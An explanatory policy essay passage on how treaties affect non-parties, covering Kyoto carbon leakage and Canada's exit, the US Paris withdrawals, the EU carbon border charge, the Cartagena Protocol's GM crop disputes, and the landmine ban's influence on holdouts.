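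*F* = *E* + *M*.

Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes and has balanced trade. It closes a steelworks that emitted 7 tonnes and imports the same steel from a dirtier plant that emits 9. Its domestic emissions fall to 93 tonnes, as its Kyoto target requires, but its footprint rises to 102.

*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) covers 40 countries that produced more than 80 percent of world emissions. It compares averages for 1997 to 2000 with averages for 2004 to 2007, because most of the countries with Kyoto limits ratified the protocol in 2002. Between the two periods, emissions per person grew by 4 percent in countries with limits and by 20 percent in the others.

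That gap may only reflect which countries chose to accept limits, since a government that expects its emissions to fall has less reason to refuse a target. So the researchers looked for something that predicts a Kyoto commitment but has no effect of its own on emissions. They chose membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. Countries that had joined the court were 44 percentage points more likely to have accepted Kyoto limits.

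With this correction, the published version, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012), estimated that domestic emissions were about 7 percent lower than they would have been without a commitment, but that footprints did not fall. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points, compared with 17 in the earlier version. The paper concluded that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions.

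Aichele and Felbermayr's second study, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), covered trade between pairs of countries in twelve industries. A country with Kyoto limits imported about 8 percent more carbon from a country without them than it otherwise would have, and those imports were about 3 percent more carbon-intensive. The evidence for leakage was robust in at least five industries, including basic metals and paper, while textiles seemed unaffected.

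There are several reasons to treat the larger conclusion with caution.

- The correction works only if membership of the court is unrelated to other causes of changing emissions. Most European states joined both the court and Kyoto, so the method could credit Kyoto with the effects of other European policies.
- China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, just before most of the ratifications, and its exports then boomed. The footprint result survived when the researchers left China out, although the estimated cut in domestic emissions shrank to 5.4 percent.
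- Eastern Europe drives much of the result. When other economists reanalysed the data from the second study, the effect was 16.5 percent for the eastern countries that were joining the EU, 5 percent for its older members and 3 percent for the rest. Kyoto barely constrained the eastern countries, whose emissions were already far below their limits. The environmental laws they had to adopt to enter the EU are a more likely cause.

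The amounts also look too small to cancel the savings. On VoxEU, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto added 84 million tonnes of carbon imports in 2005, out of total emissions of 19,500 million. The countries with limits emitted very roughly 7,000 million tonnes a year, so a 7 percent saving would be about 490 million. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan studied European manufacturing under the EU's carbon market and found no evidence of leakage, though the market gave most factories free permits in those years. Kyoto probably caused some leakage, but the evidence that leakage wiped out its benefits is weak.

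### Canada's withdrawal

Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. By 2009 its emissions were about 17 percent above that level. On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. Canada gave formal notice three days later, and the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, two weeks before the target period ended.

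Kent gave two main reasons. He said the treaty could not work because it did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, China produced 19 percent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005 and the United States 18 percent, while no other country reached 6 percent. He also said Canada would have to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars, or 1,600 dollars per family, on foreign credits to meet its target.

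American policy influenced Canada before Canada withdrew from the protocol. About three quarters of Canada's exports went to the United States, so its companies competed mostly with firms that had no Kyoto limits. In January 2010 the Canadian government replaced its national target for 2020 with a cut of 17 percent from 2005 levels, the same as the American pledge. It said it would adjust the figure to match any target Congress enacted, but Congress did not enact one.

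The American absence only partly explains Canada's withdrawal. Canada ratified the treaty more than a year after Bush rejected it, so its government knew that its main trading partner would stay out. Later governments did little to cut emissions while oil production from the tar sands grew, and the Conservatives, who had long opposed Kyoto, won a majority in May 2011. The absence of the United States did raise the cost of compliance, and it gave ministers an argument for withdrawal that many voters accepted.

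Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but declined targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Japan argued that a treaty without the United States and China covered too little of the world's emissions. The amendment that set the second-period targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### Does one exit lead to others?

Canada was the only country to withdraw from Kyoto, but exits from other treaties provide more evidence. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 572 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state left a multilateral treaty while others remained, compared with more than 74,000 ratifications. He cites research by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas showing that one exit makes others more likely.

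Schmidt studied how the remaining members of a treaty treat a state that leaves. Using 222 first exits, he compared members with non-members before and after each departure. Over the next seven years, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state than they otherwise would have, while non-members showed no similar decline. Departures from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, but departures from environmental treaties did not.

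A large emitter therefore has little to fear from leaving a climate treaty. Schmidt suggests that the remaining members have little incentive to retaliate, because they cannot stop the departing state from benefiting from a cleaner atmosphere and each bears only a small part of the harm. The findings also concern states that withdrew from a commitment, and a state that never ratified, like the United States with Kyoto, may face even milder consequences.

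### The American exits from the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 succeeded Kyoto and removed the feature the Senate had most disliked by requiring every party, rich or poor, to submit a national climate plan. Each party chooses its own target and has no legal duty to achieve it. President Barack Obama brought the United States into the agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, which made it easy for a later president to leave.

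The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Donald Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. President Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump ordered the second exit on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, he had also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, to which the Senate had consented. That withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so it cannot happen before January 2027.

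No other country had left the Paris Agreement by the time the United States withdrew for the second time. Schmidt notes that other parties responded to the first US withdrawal by reaffirming their commitments. Canada did withdraw from Kyoto, probably in large part because that treaty imposed different obligations. A government that finds its Paris target too expensive can miss it or submit a weaker one, so it does not need to leave.

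After the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the U.S. Climate Alliance, whose members adopted the national Paris target as their own. Mayors had done something similar in 2005, when they pledged to meet the Kyoto target in their cities. The alliance has about two dozen members, but their promises are easier to abandon than a permit market written into state law.

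The older state programmes have mostly survived, and some have grown stricter. In April 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to act against state climate laws and named California's permit market as an example. That September, California's legislature extended the market to 2045. The RGGI states agreed in July 2025 on a tighter cap through 2037. Washington State opened its own market in 2023, and in 2024 its voters rejected a proposal to abolish it.

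Changes of state government have done more damage to RGGI than federal pressure has. New Jersey left in 2012 under one governor and returned in 2020 under another. Virginia joined in 2021 and left at the end of 2023, and the governor it elected in November 2025 has promised to rejoin. Pennsylvania adopted rules to join in 2022, but court challenges kept it from taking part, and the state repealed the rules in a budget deal in November 2025.

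### The EU's carbon border charge

Kyoto's members had no trade rule to use against outsiders, but leakage soon prompted calls for one. The EU eventually passed its own law, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which requires importers to pay for the emissions from making certain goods abroad, at a price tied to the EU's carbon market. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers only had to report emissions, and the charge has applied to goods imported since 1 January 2026.

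The law lets importers deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. This gives an exporting country a reason to set its own price, since its treasury can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. The deduction works somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that complied with its controls.

Turkey is the best evidence that this incentive works. It sends about 40 percent of its exports to the EU, including a good deal of steel and cement. In July 2025 it passed its first climate law, which created a national carbon market with a pilot phase planned for 2026. Ministers cited the border charge as a reason. Turkey had studied carbon markets for years with help from the World Bank, but did not create one until the charge was close to taking effect.

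The charge's influence on larger exporters is harder to establish. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025. It had planned this expansion before the EU adopted the charge, and it sells only a small part of its steel to the EU, although the charge may have affected the timing. India is also building a carbon market, while objecting strongly to the charge. After concluding a trade agreement with the EU in January 2026, the Indian government said the EU had promised India any flexibility it gives to other countries.

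The financial pressure is still light. The EU is phasing out its own producers' free permits by 2034 and reduces the border charge to match, so importers pay for only a small part of the emissions at first. They cannot buy the certificates for 2026 until February 2027. Any policy change so far is therefore a response to the prospect of paying, much as South Korea responded to the prospect of a ban on its electronics.

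The United States has no federal carbon price, and bills in Congress to tax carbon-intensive imports have not passed. American companies sell relatively little steel or cement to the EU, so the EU's carbon border charge threatens few of them. The US government has instead asked for easier terms, and in a joint trade statement in August 2025 the EU promised to work on more flexibility in applying the charge.

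## The Cartagena Protocol: genetically modified crops whose main exporters stayed out

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000 and in force since September 2003, is a treaty on international trade in genetically modified (GM) organisms, mostly seeds and grain. A GM crop carries genes that scientists have added or altered, usually so that the plant survives a weedkiller or resists insects. The treaty lets an importing country examine the risks of a new GM seed before the first shipment arrives and refuse the seed.

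Like Kyoto, the Protocol does not ban trade with non-parties. But its members buy much of what the non-parties grow, which gives those members influence that Kyoto's members lacked. Seed companies and one exporting government have delayed or dropped new crops because importers had not accepted them. The treaty's contribution is harder to judge because the most important importers already had their own rules.

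### Who grows GM crops and who joined

Farmers planted 209.8 million hectares of GM crops in 2024, according to AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025). The table combines the firm's country figures, taken from Inf'OGM's *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant*, with dates from the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*.

| Country | GM area in 2024 (million hectares) | Share of world area | Status under the Protocol |
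|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.4 | 36% | Non-party, never signed |
| Brazil | 67.9 | 32% | Party since 2004 |
| Argentina | 23.8 | 11% | Signatory since 2000 |
| Canada | 11.7 | 6% | Signatory since 2001 |
| India | 11.2 | 5% | Party since 2003 |
| Paraguay | 4.4 | 2% | Party since 2004 |
| China | 3.5 | 2% | Party since 2005 |
| South Africa | 3.5 | 2% | Party since 2003 |

The Cartagena Protocol had 173 parties by July 2026, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026). The United States cannot join because the Protocol is open only to parties to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The United States signed that convention in 1993 but never ratified it, according to AMPEID's *United States of America*.

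When the Protocol took effect in 2003, the United States, Argentina and Canada grew about 90 percent of the world's GM crops. By 2024 their share had fallen to 53 percent, mainly because Brazil's GM planting had grown so fast. Brazil joined just as it was legalising GM soybeans that its farmers had been planting illegally, and membership did not slow that growth. Its GM area reached 70 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The Protocol regulates GM crops that cross borders and leaves each country to decide what its own farmers may plant.

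### How the consent procedure works

The Protocol covers "living modified organisms", which include seeds and any grain that can still sprout, but not flour or oil. Its strictest procedure, advance informed agreement, applies to organisms that the importer will release into the environment, such as seeds for planting. Articles 7 to 10 of the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol* (2000) set out the steps.

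1. Before the first shipment of a particular organism, the exporting country notifies the importing country's authorities in writing, or makes the exporter do so.
2. The authorities acknowledge the notice within 90 days.
3. Within 270 days of the notice, they approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. They must carry out or obtain a risk assessment, but they may refuse a seed even if the science is uncertain. Silence does not count as consent.

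Article 11 sets a lighter procedure for bulk commodities because the exporting countries insisted on it. Grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms, so tracking every GM variety would have been expensive. A party that approves a GM crop at home for food, feed or processing must tell the others within 15 days through an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Importing countries can then apply their own laws. A developing country without such a law can declare that it will assess the risks before a first import and decide within 270 days whether to accept it.

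These duties apply in full only between parties. The protocol's text, as published by the Biodiversity Center of Japan, defines a transboundary movement as one between two parties, and includes non-parties only for Article 17, on accidental releases, and Article 24. *Article 24. Non-Parties*, published by the Biosafety Clearing-House, requires only that trade with non-parties be "consistent with the objective of this Protocol", and allows parties to make separate arrangements with them. In October 2003 Mexico, a party, made such an arrangement with the United States and Canada on the paperwork for grain shipments.

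Article 24 gives exporting countries little reason to join. A country could lose its trade by staying out of the Montreal Protocol, but a Canadian seed company needs Japan's approval whether or not Canada ratifies the Cartagena Protocol. This puts pressure on the company to meet Japan's requirements, but hardly any on the Canadian government to accept the treaty.

### Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant wheat

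In May 2004 the American seed company Monsanto stopped developing Roundup Ready wheat, a spring wheat that tolerates the company's weedkiller Roundup. Regulators in the United States and Canada were still reviewing the crop. Monsanto (2004) gave commercial reasons: farmers were planting nearly 25 percent less spring wheat than in 1997, and only some of them would benefit from the new variety. The company had spent less than $5 million on wheat that year, out of a research budget of $500 million.

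Export customers were probably at least as important. The Canadian Wheat Board (2004), which sold western Canada's wheat abroad, said that the buyers of 87 percent of the previous year's spring wheat had refused to take GM wheat. Canada had no system that separated GM from other wheat well enough to satisfy them, so if one farmer grew GM wheat, a neighbour could lose a sale. According to The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004), even the American wheat growers' association, which supported the technology, thought market acceptance was the main problem. A Monsanto spokeswoman denied that consumers were in revolt, but acknowledged that a lack of support from farmers had played a part.

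Monsanto changed its plans although neither government had told it to. The buyers' refusal was also mostly a commercial decision. No importing country had yet rejected the wheat under the Protocol, which had been in force for only eight months. Monsanto had little to lose by giving up a small product, so the episode does not show that buyers could have stopped a more valuable one. By 2004 GM soybeans already covered most American soybean land, and Europe and Japan were buying them. Both had approved the beans in 1996, before many consumers had heard of the technology.

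### China's rejection of American maize

A much costlier dispute began when the Swiss company Syngenta started selling American farmers Viptera, a maize with the insect-resistance gene MIR162, in the 2011 season. The United States had approved it, but China had not. Syngenta applied to China in 2010 and received approval only in December 2014, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *Syngenta Settles U.S. Corn Litigation*.

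In November 2013 China found MIR162 in American shipments and began turning them away. Viptera had mixed with other maize in the field and in storage, so farmers who had never bought the seed lost sales too. AgWeb's *Farmers Sue Syngenta Over Viptera* reported claims by the farmers' lawyers that China had rejected 131 million bushels and that the fall in prices had cost growers as much as $3 billion. China may have had other motives. It held large stocks of maize, and its domestic prices were well above the world price, so a ban on imports also protected its own farmers.

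The farmers and grain companies that sued Syngenta asked American courts to settle a new legal question. Endres and Schlessinger (2015), in *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation*, explain that earlier lawsuits over stray GM crops had involved varieties without full approval for human consumption in the United States. Syngenta's corn was legal where it grew and lacked only foreign approval.

In September 2015 a federal court in Kansas allowed the main negligence claims to go ahead. It ruled that a manufacturer must take reasonable care not to sell a product in a way that risks widespread harm when customers use it as intended. American approval did not protect Syngenta from liability, and the court accepted the farmers' comparison with a driver's licence, which does not excuse careless driving.

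Syngenta also argued that limiting the launch would have made no difference, because China had a zero-tolerance policy and some MIR162 would have reached it through stray pollen and mixed grain however carefully the company sold the seed. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas replied that, because China tested only a small share of the grain, the farmers had to show only that a limited launch would probably have avoided the embargo, not that it would have kept out every kernel.

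In June 2017 a jury awarded Kansas farmers about $218 million in damages against Syngenta. The company agreed to settle that September, before any appeals court had reviewed the verdict, and later put the settlement total at $1.51 billion. The *Final Order and Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2018) covered about 652,000 farmers, grain handlers and ethanol plants. Syngenta did not admit liability.

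American courts therefore made a foreign government's decision matter in domestic law, though Congress and the regulators had changed nothing. Syngenta had earned money from selling the seed in 2011, while many of the losses fell on farmers who had not bought it. After the settlement, a seed company planning an early launch had to count such losses as a possible cost of its own. Because the case was settled, no higher court has confirmed that the duty exists.

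### Waiting for importers before launch

In 2007, before Syngenta launched Viptera, the seed industry's American trade association, the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), arranged an agreement in which companies promised not to sell new seeds until the major export markets had approved them. According to farmdoc daily (2018), China did not then count as a major market for maize, but its growing purchases soon put that in doubt.

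The policy also assumed that the importing country had a "functioning regulatory system", one that makes predictable, scientific decisions without undue political interference. Syngenta argued that China's system did not meet this standard (AgroPages, *$218 million Syngenta verdict exposes biotech firms to whims of foreign regulators*). The grain trader Cargill, which also sued, said that other seed companies did wait for markets like China (Feedstuffs, 2014).

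Farmers could not legally enforce the promise, at least in Kansas. They had argued that Syngenta took on a duty to them when it adopted BIO's policy. The federal court rejected this in 2017 because Kansas law recognises such a duty only for physical harm, and the farmers' losses were only financial. They could still argue that Syngenta was careless to sell the seed so early.

The clearest sign that companies changed their conduct came from Dow, another American seed company. The United States cleared Dow's Enlist maize, which tolerates two weedkillers, in September 2014, but Dow held back its full launch until China approved the maize in June 2017. A delay of almost three years is expensive because a patent keeps running while the seed is off the market. But the Syngenta lawsuits were in court during that time, so fear of being sued may explain the delay just as well as BIO's policy does.

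Under the policy, a country's influence depends on how much it buys, whether or not it has joined the Protocol. China would have counted as a major market for maize even if it had never joined, while a small member country that buys little grain can do almost nothing to delay a crop's launch.

### Argentina's drought-tolerant wheat

In the fourth episode, Argentina approved HB4, a drought-tolerant wheat from the Argentine company Bioceres, in October 2020, but made Brazil's agreement to import it a formal condition of commercial sale. Brazil was by far the largest buyer of Argentine wheat, and its millers had threatened to buy wheat elsewhere. Brazil's biosafety commission accepted flour made from HB4 in November 2021, and Argentina lifted its restriction in May 2022.

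Argentina is a signatory to the Protocol and Brazil is a party, but Argentina's practice of considering export markets before approving a new GM crop is older than the treaty. From the late 1990s until about 2012, Argentina generally waited for the EU to accept a crop first because it wanted to keep its customers.

In August 2024 the US Department of Agriculture concluded that farmers could safely grow the same wheat, HB4, without considering whether importers would accept it. Argentina's government had required approval in the main export markets before commercial planting. The United States left that condition to the industry, and American wheat organisations said that planting should wait for those approvals.

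### What did the treaty add?

The importers in these episodes had begun regulating GM crops before they joined the Protocol.

| Importer | Crop in question | Earlier national rules | Protocol took effect there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Monsanto's wheat | Approval law from 1990 | September 2003 |
| Japan | Monsanto's wheat | Compulsory food-safety review from 2001 | February 2004 |
| China | Syngenta's maize | Safety regulations of 2001, covering imports | September 2005 |
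| Brazil | HB4 wheat | Biosafety law of 1995 | February 2004 |

The EU had gone furthest, halting approvals of new GM crops after October 1998, when several member states refused to support any more until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. American maize exporters lost most of their European market in those years, long before the Protocol could have had any effect. Monsanto, Syngenta and Argentina would therefore probably have faced much the same pressure without the treaty.

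This does not fully settle the question, because a government may change its law to prepare for joining a treaty. China signed the Protocol in August 2000 and issued its regulations the following May. It was also about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which gave it a reason to replace informal controls on farm imports with published rules.

The treaty's effect is easier to see in Japan and South Korea, two large buyers of American maize. Japan had relied on non-binding guidelines to control environmental risks from GM crops. Its 2003 law implementing the Protocol made approval compulsory, including for grain that might spill and sprout on its way from the port. South Korea passed a law in 2001 and brought it into force on 1 January 2008, the day the Protocol took effect there. The treaty therefore affected American companies even though the United States had not joined, because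 they had to comply with both laws. These laws added an environmental review to the food-safety checks that exporters already faced.

The largest change came in countries that had no biosafety law. From 2001, the UN Environment Programme helped more than 100 countries draft one, with money from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund. Many drafts did not become law, but Kenya passed a law in 2009, Ghana in 2011 and Nigeria in 2015. These governments gained the staff and procedures to assess genetically modified seeds themselves, and they could cite the protocol when an exporter objected.

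That had little influence on the large exporters, since most of these countries buy only a small part of the exporters' crops. Countries could also refuse GM imports without the treaty. In 2002 Zambia, which had no biosafety law and had not yet joined the Protocol, refused American food aid because it contained GM maize, even though millions of its people were short of food.

Some countries have since used their new laws to approve GM crops. Kenya approved an insect-resistant cotton and Nigeria an insect-resistant cowpea, and Ghana began growing GM cowpeas in 2025. A company can hardly sell GM seed lawfully where no authority has the power to approve it, so the treaty, which many campaigners had supported as a way to slow the spread of GM crops, also opened some markets to them.

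### The exporters' case at the World Trade Organization

The exporters responded to the importers mainly through trade law. The negotiators had not decided whether the Protocol or trade law should prevail. The preamble, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2020), states that the Protocol does not change a party's rights and duties under existing agreements, but also that it is not subordinate to them.

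In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the EU's freeze on approvals. The EU argued that the panel should interpret WTO rules in light of the Protocol, which lets a country act before the science is certain. It relied on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to consider "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties".

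In its report of September 2006, the panel took the last two words of that phrase, "the parties", to mean every member of the WTO. Many members, including all three countries that had brought the case, had not joined the Protocol, so the panel had no duty to take it into account. The panel said it could still consult another treaty for the ordinary meaning of a word, much as it might consult a dictionary, but it did not find this necessary here.

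The same year, a study group of the United Nations' International Law Commission criticised this reading. Hardly any treaty has exactly the same members as another, so a panel that followed this reading would almost never have to consider outside law. The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi, who led the group, warned that trade law would end up isolated from the rest of international law. Under the alternative reading, a panel asks only whether the countries in the dispute have joined both treaties. That would not have helped the EU, because none of the three complainants was a party to the Protocol. On either reading, a treaty offers its members little protection when a non-party sues them.

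The panel found that the EU had in practice suspended approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, causing undue delay. It also ruled against bans in six member states because proper risk assessments did not support them. It did not decide whether GM food was safe or object to the EU requiring approval before sale.

The exporters therefore won the case, but the obstacle remained. The EU had resumed approvals in May 2004, under stricter labelling rules. In 2015 it gave member states more freedom to ban the planting of GM crops, and most used it. Companies still needed European approval before they could safely launch a new soybean in America.

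The United States got a more specific promise by bargaining directly with China. In the trade agreement the two countries signed in January 2020, China agreed to decide on applications to import GM crops within 24 months on average. It had taken more than four years to approve MIR162, a GM maize.

### Mexico's maize measures

A second trade ruling forced Mexico, a party to the Protocol, to withdraw a restriction on GM maize. In February 2023 the Mexican government banned GM maize in dough and tortillas and ordered its agencies to replace it gradually in other food and in animal feed, citing risks to health and to native varieties. Farmers first domesticated maize in Mexico. The country is also the largest foreign buyer of American maize, most of which is GM and goes to feed livestock.

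The United States challenged the measures under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). In December 2024 a dispute panel upheld all seven US claims. It found that Mexico had not based the measures on a suitable risk assessment and that they broke Mexico's commitments on market access. If Mexico had not complied, the United States could have raised tariffs on Mexican goods, a serious threat because about four fifths of Mexico's exports go to the United States.

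Mexico declared the measures void in February 2025. The next month it amended its constitution to ban the planting of GM maize, but the ban did not affect American grain. It had already let GM cotton almost disappear by approving no new varieties after 2019. According to Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of GM crops, the area planted with GM cotton fell from 240,000 hectares in 2018 to about 10,000 in 2024.

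Mexico kept control over which crops could be planted there, but not over which it imported. Under the two rulings, importing countries can still require approval for each new crop if they assess the risks and decide within a reasonable time. A broad ban is much harder to defend, especially for a country that depends on the exporter's market.

### What the exporters kept

None of the three main non-parties adopted the Protocol's approach at home. American agencies still review GM crops under a 1986 policy, using laws on plant pests, pesticides and food, and they do not ask whether foreign buyers have approved a crop. In Canada, a member of Parliament introduced a bill that would have required the government to study possible harm to exports before allowing a new GM seed. The House of Commons rejected it in February 2011, although the Wheat Board had asked for a similar test seven years earlier.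 Argentina does consider its export markets, but this has not made it cautious overall. It approved a record 13 new GM varieties in late 2024 and 2025, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Record number of commercial approvals for GM crops in Argentina*.

Planting of GM crops in the United States also grew. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops, counted 42.8 million hectares in 2003, the year the Protocol took effect, and 79.9 million in 2024 (ISAAA 2026), somewhat more than AgbioInvestor's figure. Nearly all American soybeans and maize are now GM, but twenty years after Monsanto gave up its GM wheat variety, farmers in the United States and Canada were still growing no GM wheat for sale.

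## The landmine and cluster munition bans: non-parties that followed a norm, and the recent retreat

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on it or comes near it. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters many smaller explosives, some of which fail to go off on landing and can kill people years later. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also known as the Ottawa Convention, bans antipersonnel mines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans cluster munitions. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty.

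Seed companies waited for foreign approval of their crops because they could lose sales. An army that buys mines for its own use doesn't face that risk, so the landmine and cluster munition bans could influence non-parties mainly through reputation. The bans seemed to have that influence for about fifteen years, as several non-parties stopped laying, making or exporting antipersonnel mines. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some governments have returned to weapons they had given up.

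### A strict treaty without the major powers

Governments first tried to control mines through the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that included the major military powers. In May 1996, its parties tightened the treaty's protocol on mines. They worked by consensus, so any one of them could block a proposal. The resulting Amended Mines Protocol leaves antipersonnel mines legal, but they must be detectable with ordinary detectors, and those scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves or stop working after a set time.

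Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, thought this far too weak. At a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, he invited governments to come back by December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria, Norway, Belgium, Mexico, South Africa and several other countries prepared the text with him. They worked closely with a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

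The United States also said it wanted a ban, and in November 1996 it proposed a United Nations resolution calling for one. But it preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which includes Russia, China and India and also works by consensus. That conference never began negotiations on mines, so the alternative to the strict treaty may have been no new treaty.

American negotiators attended the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, where a two-thirds majority could decide. They asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay for some duties, and a right to leave the treaty in wartime. They also wanted the definition of antipersonnel mines to exclude those that American forces scatter among antitank mines to protect them. The other governments refused.

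The mine ban's supporters had several reasons to accept a treaty without the United States. An exception for one border would have encouraged other countries to ask for their own. Finland, for example, relied on mines to defend its border with Russia. Exempting mines that destroy themselves would have let rich armies keep theirs while poorer armies gave up their cheaper ones. A ban without exceptions is also easier to check, since monitors need only establish that a party has laid a mine, not where it was laid or what type it is. Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, among the countries with the most mines in the ground, were ready to sign whatever the United States did.

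The Mine Ban Treaty needed forty ratifications to take effect, regardless of whether those countries produced or stockpiled mines. No country could therefore block it by staying out, as Russia could have blocked the Kyoto Protocol. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty, and it took effect on 1 March 1999.

President Bill Clinton's administration declined to sign because the treaty would have barred American mines from the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022). The United States still has not signed, so it is not bound by even the limited obligations of a signatory.

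### Bower's account of how the ban reached outsiders

In a 2015 article and the book *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower gives the fullest explanation of how such a treaty can influence states that reject it. He starts from the older laws of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers and forbid weapons that cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. The United States, Russia, China and India all accept these rules, and all four joined the Amended Mines Protocol. Supporters of the landmine ban presented it as a requirement of the same rules, because civilians can set off a mine as easily as soldiers can.

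It is awkward for a holdout to reject the landmine ban outright, because it can say that it never consented to the treaty but cannot easily say that it does not care about civilians. Most holdouts therefore say that they share the treaty's aim, need more time, or use mines responsibly. China, for example, has regularly voted for the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution in support of the treaty. In December 2014 the US State Department said it was looking for solutions that would "ultimately allow us to accede to the convention".

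Critics can then use these statements against the governments that made them. A non-party that lays mines has to defend the harm and explain why it is acting against its own declared aim. Bower argues that repeated criticism like this makes using mines more politically damaging, and that officials gradually come to see restraint as normal.

Some holdouts have recently adopted the language of the cluster munition ban. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the research arm of the campaigns against both weapons, reported that Israel and Cambodia had protested against the alleged use of cluster munitions on their territory, although neither has joined the ban. It is easy for a government to protest an attack on its own territory, but doing so makes it harder for that government to defend using the weapon later.

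In January 2020, President Donald Trump cancelled his predecessor's restrictions on antipersonnel mines. The White House said the restrictions could put American troops "at a severe disadvantage". The head of the treaty's secretariat replied that nobody can use such mines responsibly, and the European Union called their use by anyone, anywhere, unacceptable. The administration kept its policy despite this criticism, and the policy changed only after Trump lost the 2020 election.

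Bower followed the record to 2014, using counts from the ICBL's annual *Landmine Monitor*. More than 50 states had once made antipersonnel mines, but by 2014 the Monitor listed only 11 that still made them or kept the option open. By its estimate, about four of these were making them. Egypt, Israel and Nepal had stopped production without joining the treaty. In the year to October 2014, the Monitor recorded new use by only two governments, Syria and Myanmar, and by the forces of Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway region that no state recognised. State exports had almost ended, and at least nine non-parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India, had formal moratoriums on some or all exports.

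The selection objection applies strongly to the export figures. The American moratorium dates from 1992 and the Russian one from 1994, before anyone had drafted the treaty. The treaty then removed most of the remaining customers, because some 160 governments promised not to acquire mines, and a non-party gave up little by not selling them. The figures on use are better evidence, but they also depend on which countries were at war.

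### American policy from 1992 to 2025

American policy changed many times in these years, and presidents made most of the changes alone. In American usage, a persistent mine is one that does not destroy or deactivate itself and so stays dangerous indefinitely.

| Date | What changed | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Congress banned exports of antipersonnel mines for one year, and later extended the ban several times | Statute |
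| February 1996 | Congress passed a one-year moratorium on use, to start in February 1999, except along borders and in demilitarised zones | Statute |
| 1996 | Clinton ended the use of persistent mines outside Korea | Executive policy |
| February 2004 | George W. Bush limited persistent mines to Korea until 2010 and ruled them out everywhere after that, but left other mines available worldwide | Executive policy |
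| June to September 2014 | Barack Obama ended production and acquisition, limited all use to Korea, and promised to destroy mines not needed there | Executive policy, issued as a directive in 2016 |
| January 2020 | Trump let commanders use non-persistent mines anywhere in major or exceptional operations | Executive policy |
| June 2022 | Joe Biden restored Obama's limits and ruled out exports and transfers | Executive policy |
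| November and December 2024 | Biden approved two deliveries of mines to Ukraine | Executive decision |
| 2 December 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the limits on where forces may use mines, after Trump had rescinded Biden's policy | Executive policy, interim |

The only lasting statutory limit was on exports. It survived three changes of president, and Congress's 2007 extension ran until October 2014. The moratorium on use was much weaker, because in 1998, before it was due to start, Congress let the president waive it. The later limits on use were all executive policy, and after 2014 each new president from the other party reversed them.

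Because of Korea, even sympathetic presidents went no further. In 2022 Stanley Brown, a State Department official, explained that South Korea owned the minefields in the demilitarised zone, so the United States would not have to maintain them. But the treaty forbids a party to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it bans, which would have prevented American forces from helping to defend South Korea behind its mines. Biden told the Pentagon to look for alternatives. The senior Republicans on four congressional committees objected to his policy and asked whether it would give Russia, China or North Korea any reason to join the treaty. At the time the United States had about 3 million antipersonnel mines in stock.

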